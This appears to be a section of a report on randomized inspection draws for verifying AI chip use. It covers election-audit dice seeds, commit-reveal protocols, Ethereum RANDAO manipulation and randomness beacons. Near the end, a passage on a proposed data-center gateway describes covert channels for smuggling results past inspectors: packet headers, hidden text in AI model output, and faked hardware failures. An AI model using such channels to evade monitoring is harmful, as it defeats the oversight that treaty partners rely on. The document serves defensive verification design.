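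The IAEA has since moved toward using information about each country to plan its inspections. In what it calls State-level approaches, it considers how a particular country could obtain material for a weapon and concentrates inspections on those routes. These plans can include random and unannounced visits. Some governments, notably Russia's, have objected that tailoring inspections to each country gives the agency's staff too much discretion and could let other countries' intelligence services influence them.

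The OPCW's weighted draw is a compromise between the two positions. Information makes some plants more likely to be inspected, but every eligible plant keeps some chance, and the Secretariat has to publish the formula it says it used. A similar rule for chips could give more weight to sites with unexplained power use, as long as both sides agreed on the weights before the draw. An inspector that could privately change a site's weight would regain the power to target it, even if the draw itself were fair.

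## Dice and public seeds in election audits

In Colorado, anyone with a computer can repeat the draw that decides which paper ballots officials will check after an election, whereas an OPCW member state cannot do this for the draw that selects its chemical plants for inspection.

Election officials often check counts they produced themselves, so they have a reason to hide mistakes. If a scanner misread the ballots in one precinct, an official who chose the sample could leave that precinct out. A losing candidate who hears that a few hundred ballots matched the count will therefore want to know who picked them. The election office corresponds to the operator, the losing side to the inspector, and the list of ballots to the register.

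A *risk-limiting audit* compares a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. If the sample doesn't support the result strongly enough, officials draw more ballots and may eventually count every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome.

Suppose the reported winner leads by 5% of the ballots. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so a wrong outcome requires errors on at least 2.5% of the ballots. A random sample of 139 includes at least one of these with probability

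1 − 0.975^139 ≈ 0.97.

As with chips, this holds only if nobody could steer or foresee the sample.

### Rolling for precincts

Older audits usually selected whole precincts. Some election offices chose them with a vendor's software. Hall, a researcher on voting technology, criticized this practice because software is easy to modify and very hard to verify, especially when the vendor keeps the code secret. He pointed instead to *The Role of Dice in Election Audits* (2006), by Arel Cordero, David Wagner and David Dill. The paper assumes that officials would be unwilling or unable to use a cryptographic random number generator properly, and recommends ten-sided dice.

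The faces of a ten-sided die run from 0 to 9, so each roll gives one digit. A county with 640 precincts can number them 000 to 639 and roll a red die for the hundreds, a white one for the tens and a blue one for the units. If the dice show 4, 1 and 7, the county audits precinct 417. If the number is above 639 or the precinct has already been chosen, the official rolls again, a method called rejection sampling.

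Drawing slips of paper from a drum is as easy to understand as rolling dice, but it is fair only if someone has mixed the slips well. The numbered balls for the missile shelters would have had the same problem. A die needs no mixing, and a suspicious observer can test it by rolling it a few hundred times.

Dice still leave room for cheating:

- Someone can load a die. If the red die never shows 0, no precinct from 000 to 099 will ever come up.
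- An official who decides which die gives the hundreds after seeing the roll can choose among up to six precincts.
- An official can call an unwelcome roll invalid because the die hit someone's hand or landed at an angle.
- An official can change the numbering of the precincts afterwards.

Observers can prevent most of this by inspecting the dice and insisting that the office publish the numbering, the order of the dice and the definition of a valid roll beforehand.

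Cordero reported in *Election Audits* (2006), a short conference talk, that a few officials were wary of dice because they feared an association with gambling, while others embraced them. He also had to give up technically better methods for simpler ones. In 2007, academics recommended ten-sided dice to a working group reviewing California's audit law, according to Capitol Weekly's *When Dungeons & Dragons meets California elections*.

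### Colorado's audit, step by step

Colorado has audited every statewide election this way since 2017. It uses dice only to make a seed, and software does the rest. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. At least 32 days before the election, the Secretary of State publishes the risk limit. It may not exceed 5% for a statewide contest in counties that can compare individual ballots with the machine's records.
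2. On the Friday after election day, the Secretary names the contests to audit, including at least one statewide contest in a general election.
3. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county files two lists. The *ballot manifest* shows how many ballot cards (sheets of paper) are in each batch and which container holds the batch. The *cast vote records* show how the machine read each card. The county hashes both files and uploads the files and their hashes to the Secretary's office.
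4. On the thirteenth day, the Secretary holds a public meeting where people roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The digits, in order, form the seed, which the office publishes immediately.
5. Software uses the seed to choose cards from the manifests, and the office publishes the selection before midnight.
6. In each county, a board of voters nominated by the two major parties checks the seals on the containers, oversees the retrieval of the chosen cards and records the votes on them.
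7. The Secretary's office compares these votes with the machine's records and draws more cards if the evidence is too weak.

The third step fixes the register. It also guards against omissions from it, because the county must keep the manifest independently of the voting system and check that it lists as many cards as the machine has records.

Colorado's audits are only partly random. The Secretary of State uses judgment to choose which contests to audit, after considering how close they were and whether anything about the count raised concern. An inspector of data centers might likewise choose a site for a stated reason, then select chips there by random draw.

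On November 17, 2025, participants rolled 20 dice, one for each digit of the seed, and got 54023377576816319259, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). The Secretary of State also published the audit's manifests and hashes, a video of the meeting, and the software's source code.

The office held another seed meeting on July 13, 2026, after the primary (Yellow Scene, 2026). Under the rule, the next was due on November 16, after the general election. The counties had finished the general election audit by the time the state certified the result on November 27, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026).

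### From twenty digits to one ballot

The software uses a method that Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published online. For the first ballot, it joins the seed, a comma and the number 1:

54023377576816319259,1

It computes the SHA-256 hash of this text and treats the hash as a large number. It divides that number by the number of cards on the list and adds 1 to the remainder. For the second ballot, it does the same with a 2 after the comma, and so on.

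Nobody would want to calculate SHA-256 by hand, but the remaining steps are easy. A real hash has 64 hexadecimal digits (digits in base 16, where A to F stand for 10 to 15). Suppose it had only four and came out as 3A7F. In ordinary numbers, this is

3 × 4,096 + 10 × 256 + 7 × 16 + 15 = 14,975.

If the county has 1,000 cards, dividing by 1,000 leaves a remainder of 975, so the audit board needs card 976. If the manifest lists three batches of 400, 350 and 250 cards, the first two contain cards 1 to 750, so the board opens the container with the third batch and counts to the 226th card.

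Keeping the remainder introduces modulo bias, but a full hash is so large that the effect is negligible. For a list of three million cards, the bias is less than one part in 10^70, so the software doesn't need rejection sampling.

This method needs far fewer rolls than choosing each ballot with dice. In the state's 2022 audit, counties examined 6,454 of about 3.5 million cards, according to slides on the Colorado Secretary of State's website. Each card would have needed a seven-digit number, and nearly two-thirds of the seven-digit numbers would have been too high to match a card. Choosing the whole sample from one list with dice alone would have taken about 128,000 rolls.

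The slides also report 186 discrepancies among 233,223 votes. Most apparently occurred because someone had pulled the wrong ballot or typed in the wrong vote. Chip inspectors should expect similar mistakes, such as a technician bringing the chip from the next slot. They will need a way to correct these mistakes without accusing the operator of cheating or letting it swap chips at will.

### Weak points in the ceremony

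Under Colorado's rule, the Secretary of State randomly selects who will roll from the members of the public who attend, and staff roll only if nobody comes. But employees rolled the die in 2020, according to The Herald Times' *Confirming elections in Colorado begins with the roll of a dice* (2020). Staff were also due to roll in November 2022 and March 2024 while the public watched online, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2022) and its 2024 notice of the same name.

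This may not have broken any rule, since the public can't roll dice at an online meeting, but it made the audit depend more on the office's honesty. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* (2025) invited the public to roll the dice in person again.

Other states also differ in who rolls the dice. In May 2026, 20 participants at a public event in Georgia rolled one digit each (Homan, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*, 2026). In November, ten state employees in Pennsylvania rolled the dice on a livestream (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election*, 2026).

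Colorado's dice could also be rolled before counties have fixed their lists, because the rule lets the Secretary change any of the audit's requirements by order. In 2022 an order moved the roll to 10 a.m. on the tenth day. Under the 2024 text, counties have until 2 p.m. that day to file their lists, so a similar order that left this deadline in place would let a county see the seed first. The rule also sets no date for publishing the hashes, so outsiders may have to trust the office that the lists were filed before the roll.

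Once 19 of the seed's 20 digits are known, someone with a laptop can compute the ten possible samples before the final roll. If that person can then have an unwelcome roll declared invalid, they get a second draw. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, that would double the operator's chance of escape. Colorado's rule doesn't say what happens if a die falls off the table. Rolling all the dice at once in a closed, transparent box, with each die labeled to show its place in the seed, would leave less room for dispute.

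The remaining weakness is the delay between the draw and the audit. In 2025, one county planned to check the seals at noon on the day after the dice roll and start pulling ballots 45 minutes later. Anyone who could open the containers overnight would know which few ballots to replace. Hall argued that the audit should follow very soon after the selection, so that the same observers can attend both and watch officials unseal the paper. Later rounds are more exposed if the software continues counting from the same seed, because anyone can then work out the second-round ballots days before the board asks for them.

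Some audits don't use the list. In Bernoulli ballot polling, officials in effect toss a weighted coin for every ballot and examine the ballot if the coin lands heads. They need to know where all the ballots are, but not how many are in each batch. An inspector could go through a data center in the same way, giving each chip a 1 in 1,000 chance of inspection. This could turn up chips that the operator had left off its register. However, someone would have to walk past every rack, and the operator might guess which racks would come last.

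Even a flawless draw can't satisfy someone who objects to something else. In July 2026, Boulder County examined 289 ballots after a primary with 100,423 voters and found no discrepancies, according to the county's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). The Republican on the board that certifies the result still refused to sign, saying his reasons had more to do with statewide election policies and the Secretary of State.

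### How long the seed has to be

A 20-digit seed can produce at most 10^20 different samples, but there are about 10^231 ways to choose 64 chips from 100,000, so nearly all samples can never be drawn. This does no harm if an operator can't find out which chips the possible samples rarely or never include, but if the seed is very short, the operator can find out by trying every value. Rescorla's *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness* examines this problem in proposals to stretch a few dice rolls into a large sample.

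The table applies the idea to the earlier example, in which 3,630 of 100,000 chips carry incriminating records and the inspector draws 64. The operator knows the formula and the length of the list, so it computes the sample for every possible seed, then runs its forbidden training on the chips that appear least often.

| Digits in the seed | Possible seeds | Chance of catching the operator |
|---|---|---|
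| 2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.91 |

With two digits, the possible samples together include at most 6,400 chips, so the operator has more than 93,000 safe ones. With three digits, about 53,000 chips are still safe. With four or five digits, a cleverer operator could do somewhat better than the table shows, but with ten, even the best choice of chips would lower the chance of detection by less than 0.001.

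Texas planned a ten-digit seed for its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026). Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) describes officials rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream. Ten fair digits would be enough against this attack, but Colorado's 20 allow for more unfair dice. If someone secretly controlled six dice, Texas would have four random digits left and Colorado would have 14.

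Two rival states could use this margin by bringing ten dice each. Even if one state had loaded all of its own, the other ten digits would still be random, as long as everyone rolled at the same time. If the cheating state could set its dice after seeing the others, it could search for a seed that it liked. (A randomness beacon could replace the dice, so that nobody has to meet.)

The main drawback of expanding a seed is that observers can no longer follow the whole draw by eye. Anyone can see a die land on 7, but few people could explain why SHA-256 then picks card 976. Most voters have to trust someone else to repeat the calculation. This objection is much weaker for chips, because two governments, or a government and an AI company, can each employ a programmer to repeat the calculation.

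### Three draws that went wrong

On December 1, 1969, the US government held a televised lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 birth dates into capsules and drew them by hand from a large glass jar. A man whose birthday was drawn early was likely to be called up. The 31 December dates had an average position of 121.5, compared with about 183.5 expected in a fair draw, and 26 of them fell in the first half.

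Statisticians noticed the pattern within weeks, after newspapers printed the results. Stephen Fienberg described the cause in *Science* in 1971. Officials had put the capsules into a box one month at a time and mixed each month with the earlier ones, so January was mixed many times and December only once. The later months stayed near the top when someone poured the capsules from the box into the jar.

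Millions of people watched this draw but could not see that the capsules were poorly mixed, because poor mixing looks much like good mixing. A rehearsal would probably have revealed the problem, since the correlation between a date's place in the year and its place in the draft was about −0.23, more than four times the typical size of a chance correlation among 366 dates. For the 1970 draft lottery, officials used random number tables to put the capsules in order before the draw.

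In May 2011, the State Department annulled the results of its lottery for diversity visas, which let people from countries with little immigration to the United States apply to live there. It had already told about 22,000 people that they had won. About 90% of them had entered on the first two days of the 30-day registration period. If entries had arrived evenly, a random draw would have picked about 7% of the winners from those two days. The department blamed a programming error, and its inspector general later found that the department had not tested the new program adequately.

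Counting the winners by date of entry would have exposed the error in minutes, before anyone received a letter. Some of the winners sued to keep their places and lost, and the department drew again in July. The department was right to redraw, but the people who lost their places had good reason to be angry. A chip agreement should say in advance which faults cancel a draw and require a test on made-up registers before the real draw, so that neither side can claim a fault just because it dislikes the result.

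In the Hot Lotto fraud, Eddie Tipton deliberately made lottery draws predictable. He worked in information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa and wrote code for the computers that picked winning numbers for several state lotteries. On a few dates each year, his code narrowed the likely combinations to a few hundred. In December 2010 he bought a ticket that won $16.5 million.

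Tipton was caught mainly because he could not collect the money. A lawyer claimed the prize for a company in Belize but would not say who had bought the ticket, so the Iowa Lottery refused to pay. In 2014, investigators released a video of the purchase, and colleagues recognized Tipton. Investigators then linked him to winning tickets in other states, from draws on November 23 and December 29 of various years. They found the code on an old lottery computer in Wisconsin, and he pleaded guilty in 2017.

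Ordinary statistical tests would probably have missed this code, because it behaved normally on almost every day of the year. If the lottery had published its software and then rolled dice in public to choose the seed, Tipton could not have known the numbers in advance. If his program had ignored the dice on the chosen dates, anyone who repeated the calculation on another computer would have got different numbers the same evening. For a draw of chips, the operator and the inspector should therefore each write their own program from the published formula and compare the two lists before an inspection starts.

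## Coin flips between distrustful parties, and Ethereum's experience

Rolling dice is a good way to choose a seed when everyone can watch the roll. But an operator and an inspector in different countries may have to agree on a seed over a network, where neither can see the other's dice. The computer scientist Manuel Blum described this problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981). In his example, a divorced couple in different cities want to decide by telephone who gets the car, and neither trusts the other to report a coin flip honestly.

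In Blum's solution, one of them commits to a secret number, the other guesses which of two groups it belongs to, and the first then reveals it. A correct guess wins the car. With numbers far too small for real use, it goes like this:

1. The guesser multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 7, and sends the product, 21.
2. The other person picks a secret number, 2, squares it, divides by 21 and sends the remainder, 4.
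3. Four numbers below 21 would have given that remainder: 2, 5, 16 and 19. A standard formula puts 2 and 19 in one group and 5 and 16 in the other. The guesser names a group.
4. The other person reveals the 2, and the guesser checks it against the 4.

The 4 doesn't help the guesser, because each group contains two of the four candidates. The other person could try to deny a correct guess by claiming that the secret was 5, but would have to find the 5 first. Anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can subtract them and get 3, a factor of 21. With large primes, finding such a number is therefore as hard as factoring their product, which nobody knows a practical way to do.

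### A seed from two secret numbers

Salted hashes serve the same purpose with simpler mathematics. In a commit-reveal exchange, each side chooses a secret number, and neither has to guess. Suppose the operator has already committed to the register of ten chips, numbered 0 to 9, and used chips 3 and 7 for an unreported training run. The two sides want to draw one chip.

1. The operator picks four random bits, 1100. The inspector picks 1011.
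2. Each adds a salt to its number, hashes the result and sends the hash.
3. When both hashes have arrived, each side sends its number and salt.
4. Each side hashes what it received and checks that it matches the earlier hash.
5. Both combine the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Here it gives 0111, which is 7 in ordinary numbers.

The inspector examines chip 7 and catches the operator. If the result had been 10 or more, they would have repeated the exchange. In a real draw, each number would have 256 bits, and the combined value would go into the seed.

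One honest party is enough to make the result random, as long as both sides open their numbers. Suppose the inspector tosses four fair coins for its bits and the operator cheats. The operator has to fix its number before it sees the inspector's. If it fixed 1100, each of the inspector's 16 possible numbers gives a different result: 0000 gives 1100, 0001 gives 1101, and so on. Since the inspector's numbers are equally likely, so are the results. The same is true for any other number the operator could have fixed, and for an honest operator facing a dishonest inspector.

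The proof assumes that the cheater's number does not depend on the honest party's number, but a careless protocol can break this assumption. An operator that sends its hash second could copy the inspector's hash. It couldn't read the inspector's number from the hash, but once the inspector revealed its number and salt, the operator could send the same ones. Any number XORed with itself gives 0000, so the draw would always pick chip 0. Both sides can prevent this by each including its own name in what it hashes.

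### The advantage of opening last

The two numbers rarely arrive at the same moment. If the inspector opens first, the operator can combine 1011 with its own 1100 and see that the draw will pick chip 7. It can then claim that a server has crashed and its number is lost. Mell, Kelsey and Shook (2017), in *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, call this hitting "the reset button". If the two sides start again, the operator has gained another draw without penalty. Whoever opens last has this *last-mover advantage*, because only that party can see the result and still prevent it.

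The table shows the value of one free redraw in the larger example, which has 100,000 chips, 3,630 of them incriminating, and a sample of 64. In the last row, the inspector wants to see inside one rack of 72 chips.

| Who opens last, and what it wants | Fair draw | With one free redraw |
|---|---|---|
| A cheating operator: a sample without incriminating chips | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| An inspector: a sample with at least one chip from the rack | 0.045 | 0.088 |

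A redraw nearly doubles either party's chance. The operator's redraw is more harmful because it helps hide a violation, whereas an inspector with a redraw still misses the rack more than nine times in ten. But over a year of monthly inspections, the inspector's probability of reaching the rack at least once rises from 0.43 with fair draws to 0.67 with one redraw each month.

### Cleve's theorem

A longer exchange could release the result gradually, so that neither side learns much more than the other at any moment. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that this can reduce the last-mover advantage but never remove it. His theorem covers two parties who flip a coin by exchanging messages without a trusted third party, when either may quit at any time. It requires an honest party to report heads or tails even if the other has quit. If two honest parties always agree on the result and the exchange has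 *r* rounds, with one message each way per round, then at least one party can shift the chance of heads or tails by at least

1 / (8r + 2).

The lower bound on the bias is 0.1 for one round and about 0.0012 for 100 rounds. Keeping the bias below 0.001 takes at least 125 rounds. The basic commit-reveal exchange does much worse than the bound. If each party commits to one bit, a party that opens last and wants heads can refuse to open whenever it sees that the result would be tails, which raises its chance of heads from 0.5 to 0.75.

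The proof uses each side's fallback, which is the result that side would report if the other quit at that moment. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are unrelated, so with fair coins they agree half the time, and at the end they always agree. The rate of agreement has to rise from 1/2 to 1 over 2r messages, so at least one message must raise it by 1/(4r) or more. A party about to send that message and hoping for heads can look at its own fallback. If it is heads, the party sends the message, which makes the other side's fallback more likely to be heads. If it is tails, the party quits, and the other side keeps its older fallback, which is less likely to be tails than the updated one would be. A party hoping for tails can do the reverse. The gains from these two strategies add up to at least 1/(4r), so at least one of them gains 1/(8r) or more. Cleve's slightly smaller figure allows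 for fallbacks that were unfair from the start.

The cheater in Cleve's proof follows the protocol exactly until it quits and needs only an ordinary computer, so better encryption would not stop it. In 2009 Moran, Naor and Segev found a protocol whose bias over r rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/r, as Cleve's bound does. But it is far more complicated than commit-reveal, and it produces only one random bit, while a seed needs many.

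Remedies for chip draws therefore have to change one of the theorem's assumptions. They can penalize quitting, let someone else finish the draw, keep the result unknown until it is too late to quit, or let the honest party refuse a new draw.

### How Ethereum's validators produce a random value

Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ether, relies on a similar exchange every few minutes. Its participants, called *validators*, each deposit a stake of at least 32 ether. The network divides time into 12-second slots and groups them into epochs of 32 slots. In each slot, one validator may propose a block of transactions and earn a reward. A shared random value called RANDAO determines which validator gets each slot.

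*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) describes how Ethereum's RANDAO value changes. A validator that proposes a block must also sign the current epoch number with its private key. The network hashes the signature and XORs the hash into the RANDAO value. Each key can produce only one valid signature for a given epoch, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The public key therefore works like a commitment, and the validator cannot choose its contribution. It can only publish its block or withhold it, and withholding it leaves the RANDAO value unchanged.

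The value at the end of an epoch picks the proposers for the epoch after next. Someone who controls the last two slots can compute in advance the four values that would result from publishing both blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Someone who controls the last *k* slots has 2^k choices, but loses the reward for each block they withhold.

Suppose a staker with 20% of the stake controls only the last slot of an epoch. It will get five slots in the later epoch that this draw determines if it publishes its block, and eight, including the last two, if it withholds the block. Withholding gives up one block to gain three, and the last two slots will let the staker manipulate the draw again. Alpturer and Weinberg calculate that this chance is worth another 1.66 blocks to a 20% staker, so it should withhold.

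They computed the best strategy for every share of the stake, assuming that everyone else is honest and each block is worth the same. The right-hand column shows the gain relative to an honest validator.

| Share of the stake | Share of blocks with the best strategy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 4.8% |
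| 45% | 48.49% | 7.8% |

Alpturer and Weinberg also looked for signs of such manipulation. A manipulator would miss more slots at the end of an epoch than elsewhere. In about 18 months of data up to March 2024, validators missed 0.95% of slots, with no noticeable increase in the last few slots of an epoch. This is good evidence against frequent, crude manipulation, but a few well-chosen cases could go undetected, and Alpturer and Weinberg leave open whether a profitable strategy could avoid this pattern.

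Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, found that Lido, a large staking service, could have increased its slots in one epoch from seven to 16 by deliberately missing slots two epochs earlier, but did not do so.

### Why small gains on Ethereum are little comfort

The gains in the table are small because a validator must give up blocks for each redraw and can gain only more blocks in return. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) studies larger rewards that depend on which slots a validator gets. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit a proposer can make by choosing and ordering the transactions in a block. In one deliberately simplified case, anyone who proposes five or more blocks in a row gets a bonus worth ten blocks. Someone with 30% of the stake can then gain about 10% through manipulation, instead of 4.8%.

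A manipulator who wants one particular slot can do far better than these averages suggest. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, posted on an Ethereum research forum in 2025, stakers who together control 33% of validators could secure a chosen slot with a 99.5% success rate. They would wait until they held good slots near the end of an epoch, or push out someone else's block there, and then use each epoch's draw to keep such slots until the target came up. This success rate comes from a calculation, not an observed attack. An operator that wants to keep a single training run out of one sample has a similarly narrow aim.

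The price of a redraw on Ethereum is also tiny compared with what a chip draw might decide. *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees*, a post by the developers of an Ethereum game, puts the median reward for a block in July 2026 at about 0.056 ether. The developers accept this risk in parts of their game because players can buy the same kind of redraw inside it for less than a tenth of that. They estimate that a group with 10% of validators would control the last four slots, and so could choose among 16 values, about once every 44 days. An operator hiding a forbidden training run would pay for a few blocks, so a chip draw cannot rely on the block reward to keep validators honest.

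Ethereum developers have proposed changes to the way validators contribute to RANDAO. In *EIP-7998*, aryaethn suggests making each contribution depend on an earlier random value, so that validators can't compute theirs far in advance. *Unpredictable RANDAO* would have a committee produce each contribution jointly. Someone with the last *k* slots would then have k + 1 choices instead of 2^k, or six instead of 32 with five slots. Alpturer and colleagues still called RANDAO "well-known to be manipulable" in October 2026.

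### Deposits

A deposit makes a party lose money if it quits. According to Mell and colleagues, an earlier Ethereum project, also called Randao, required everyone who committed to a number to post a deposit, which they lost if they refused to reveal the number.

For a chip draw, the necessary size follows from what a redraw is worth. Suppose an operator that opens last sees a sample that will expose it. A redraw gives it a 0.094 chance of escape, in which case it keeps its gain G and avoids its penalty R. The deposit must therefore be more than

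0.094 × (G + R).

If the training run and the penalty are each worth $1 billion, this is about $188 million. A harsher penalty for cheating requires a larger deposit because it gives the operator more reason to refuse.

Alpturer and colleagues tested a more selective penalty for Ethereum. A validator would lose 1.125 units for missing the last slot of an epoch and 0.14 units for missing the slot seven places earlier. Missing all of the last eight slots would cost nine units, because the formula charges more for misses that come together. A large enough unit can make manipulation almost worthless, although larger stakers require larger penalties. Honest solo validators miss perhaps 1–2% of their slots by accident, usually when it doesn't matter, and would pay little. A chip agreement could similarly charge nothing for a failure before anyone has opened a number, a large sum for a failure afterwards,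 and still more for a second failure.

A regulator can hold a company's deposit and keep it if a court agrees. Two rival states would need a bank that both trust to hold the money and decide whether a crash was real. Even then, a government might be willing to lose $188 million if it expects a forbidden model to give it a lasting military advantage.

### Secrets that cannot get lost

Mell and colleagues try to remove the excuse instead, using a series of numbers called a *Merlin chain*, after the wizard who lives backwards in *The Once and Future King*. Suppose a state expects to take part in up to 1,000 draws. It picks a random number V₁₀₀₀, hashes it to get V₉₉₉, hashes that to get V₉₉₈, and so on down to V₀, which it publishes. It reveals V₁ in the first draw, V₂ in the second, and so on. Anyone can check each number by hashing it and comparing the result with the previous one. Nobody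 can work out the next number from the earlier ones, because that would mean reversing the hash.

The state keeps a copy of V₁₀₀₀ in another building. If its computer fails, it can fetch the copy and recalculate every number in the chain, so "we lost it" is no longer believable. But the chain doesn't force anyone to reveal the next number, so between states it is useful only if the treaty also punishes refusal.

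The copy is also a target for spies. An operator that stole the inspector's V₁₀₀₀ could calculate all the inspector's future numbers, combine them with its own and predict every draw. Two states might prefer to use a separate random number for each draw and keep each backup in its own sealed envelope, so that one theft would compromise only one draw.

A third party could hold the backups and open them if a state refused to reveal its numbers. The draw would then always finish, but a dishonest third party could tell one side the other's numbers. Splitting each backup among several countries reduces this risk, much as some randomness beacons split a key among many organizations.

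### A random order of opening

Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, try to stop a cheater from arranging to reveal their secret number last. Each participant hashes a secret number, then hashes the result. Everyone publishes the double hash first, then the single hash. A formula combines the single hashes to set the order in which participants reveal their secret numbers. In a version that does most of the work outside the blockchain, a draw with three participants cost about $4.46 in fees at late-2024 prices.

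Two states would gain very little from this method. A lone cheater among 100 participants would open last only 1% of the time, but with two participants it opens last half the time, so a cheating operator in the chip example would escape with probability 0.14 instead of 0.18. Whoever is last to reveal its single hash sees the order before anyone else and can refuse if it dislikes its place. If the draw then restarts without penalty, the operator can keep refusing until it gets to open last, which removes even that improvement. Lee and Gee also require deposits, and they leave formal security proofs and an economic analysis to future work.

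### Delaying the result

A *delay function* is a calculation that takes a long time even on a fast computer. One such function squares a number, divides the result by a very large fixed number, keeps the remainder, and repeats these steps billions of times. Each step needs the answer to the previous one, so a thousand computers would finish no sooner than one. With a *verifiable* delay function, anyone can check the final answer quickly.

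Suppose the operator and the inspector must open their numbers within five minutes, and turning the combined number into a seed takes an hour. The party that opens last then has to decide whether to refuse before it can know which chips the seed will pick. It can still force a restart by refusing, but it gains nothing on average.

Mell and colleagues describe a related method that also prevents the restart. Each party puts its number in a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes others at least an hour to solve, and every party reveals its number after five minutes. If one party refuses, the others solve its puzzle and finish the draw. The parties would also need proof that each puzzle contains a usable number.

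These methods don't need a court, a bank or a neutral country, which makes them attractive for two rival states. But they depend on an estimate of how fast the other side can compute. If the operator has secretly built a machine 12 times faster than expected, it can finish the hour's calculation in five minutes and then choose whether to refuse. If the delay were extended to a day, the machine would have to be 288 times faster than expected to finish in five minutes.

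A longer delay also gives an operator with a faster machine more time to cheat. If the operator's machine is only twice as fast as the inspector's, the operator learns the sample half an hour early with a one-hour delay, and 12 hours early with a one-day delay. That is plenty of time to replace two or three incriminating chips. The inspector would have to freeze the data center, or at least watch its doors, before the calculation begins.

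### Refusal as a violation

The simplest remedy is for the treaty to treat an operator that won't reveal its number as if it were guilty. Shavit suggested the same rule for an operator that won't hand over a chip. A cheating operator that sees an incriminating sample would then gain nothing by refusing, except keeping the details of the training run secret.

An honest operator may also fail to open its number because of a crash. Suppose 5% of operators are cheating, honest ones fail to open their numbers in 1% of draws, and cheating ones refuse whenever the sample would expose them, which happens in 91% of draws. After a single failure to open, the probability that the operator is cheating rises from 0.05 to about 0.83. That is strong evidence, but a treaty partner might hesitate to accuse another state when there is a one-in-six chance that it is innocent. Backup copies of the number reduce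 this problem. The treaty could give the operator an hour to fetch one, with the data center frozen in the meantime, and count only a longer delay as a violation.

Having the operator always open first would also help. It would not yet know the inspector's number, so it couldn't tell a good draw from a bad one and would have no reason to refuse selectively. The inspector could wait to open its own number until its team was at the entrance, giving the operator only a few minutes' notice.

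This order gives the inspector the last-mover advantage, but a quota can make that advantage worthless. Suppose the inspector has 12 visits a year, and each refusal to open uses up one of them. If it refuses every draw that misses the rack it wants to see, it still gets only 12 draws, so its chance of reaching that rack during the year stays at 0.43 and it carries out fewer inspections.

For two states, the most practical combination is therefore a fixed order in which the operator goes first, backup copies, a limit on visits and a clear rule on refusal. This needs only ordinary computers. A delay function could add protection if the states can agree on how fast each other's machines might be. Random ordering adds little, and deposits suit companies better than states.

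### Coin flips in a data-center gateway

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 uses coin flips between operator and inspector for a different purpose. The device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It sits on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world, hashes the traffic, and sends the hashes to the inspector, who can later ask for the data behind any of them.

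An operator could hide messages in the *headers* of network packets, which carry technical details such as port numbers and the starting number for counting the data in a connection. The sender can choose some of these values freely, so the gateway overwrites them. The new values must be unpredictable, because attackers could otherwise guess them and hijack connections. But if either side supplied the random values alone, that side could hide messages in them.

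The operator and inspector therefore each bring a device that generates random numbers. The devices commit to long lists of values, then reveal and combine them, for instance with XOR. They do this in advance so that packets don't have to wait for a coin flip. The gateway uses the values in strict order, and both sides can check that it used the right one each time by watching the outgoing traffic through passive optical splitters.

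The coin flip's description gives no rule for a side that refuses to open its list, but the last-mover advantage is small. An operator that rejects a whole list can choose between two lists, which lets it send about one bit. Forcing one particular 32-bit value into a header would take about four billion attempts on average. Cankaya and colleagues are more worried about messages hidden in the text that AI models produce, which could carry about 40 million bits a second out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in the worst case. They also consider an operator that fakes hardware failures and encodes information in the point where each response breaks off. At a normal failure rate, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, and the inspector can look for a suspicious number of failures.

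The inspector challenges a random sample of the hashed records, and its chance of finding a false one follows the same formula as for chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges give a chance of about 0.96, however many records there are. If only 0.01% are false, the same chance takes about 32,000 challenges. The operator sends the challenged data to a separate facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector. The inspector would therefore learn little by choosing which records to challenge, so a joint draw matters less than it does for chips.

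The operator must store all the data behind the hashes, and it could claim that a challenged record was lost. Even an honest operator might lose a few. But if the agreement excused up to three missing records in 3,200 challenges, an operator that had falsified 0.1% of its records could report every challenged false record as lost and pass about 60% of the time.

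## Public randomness beacons

A randomness beacon publishes random values on a fixed schedule, so an operator and an inspector can agree on Monday to use its value for noon on Friday. Because neither side contributes a number, neither can spoil the draw by refusing to reveal one, but both have to trust whoever runs the beacon.

The computer scientist Michael Rabin proposed randomness beacons in 1983. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version as one that regularly broadcasts a random integer with a timestamp and a digital signature. Rabin thought this could help two people sign a contract at a distance when neither wants to sign first.

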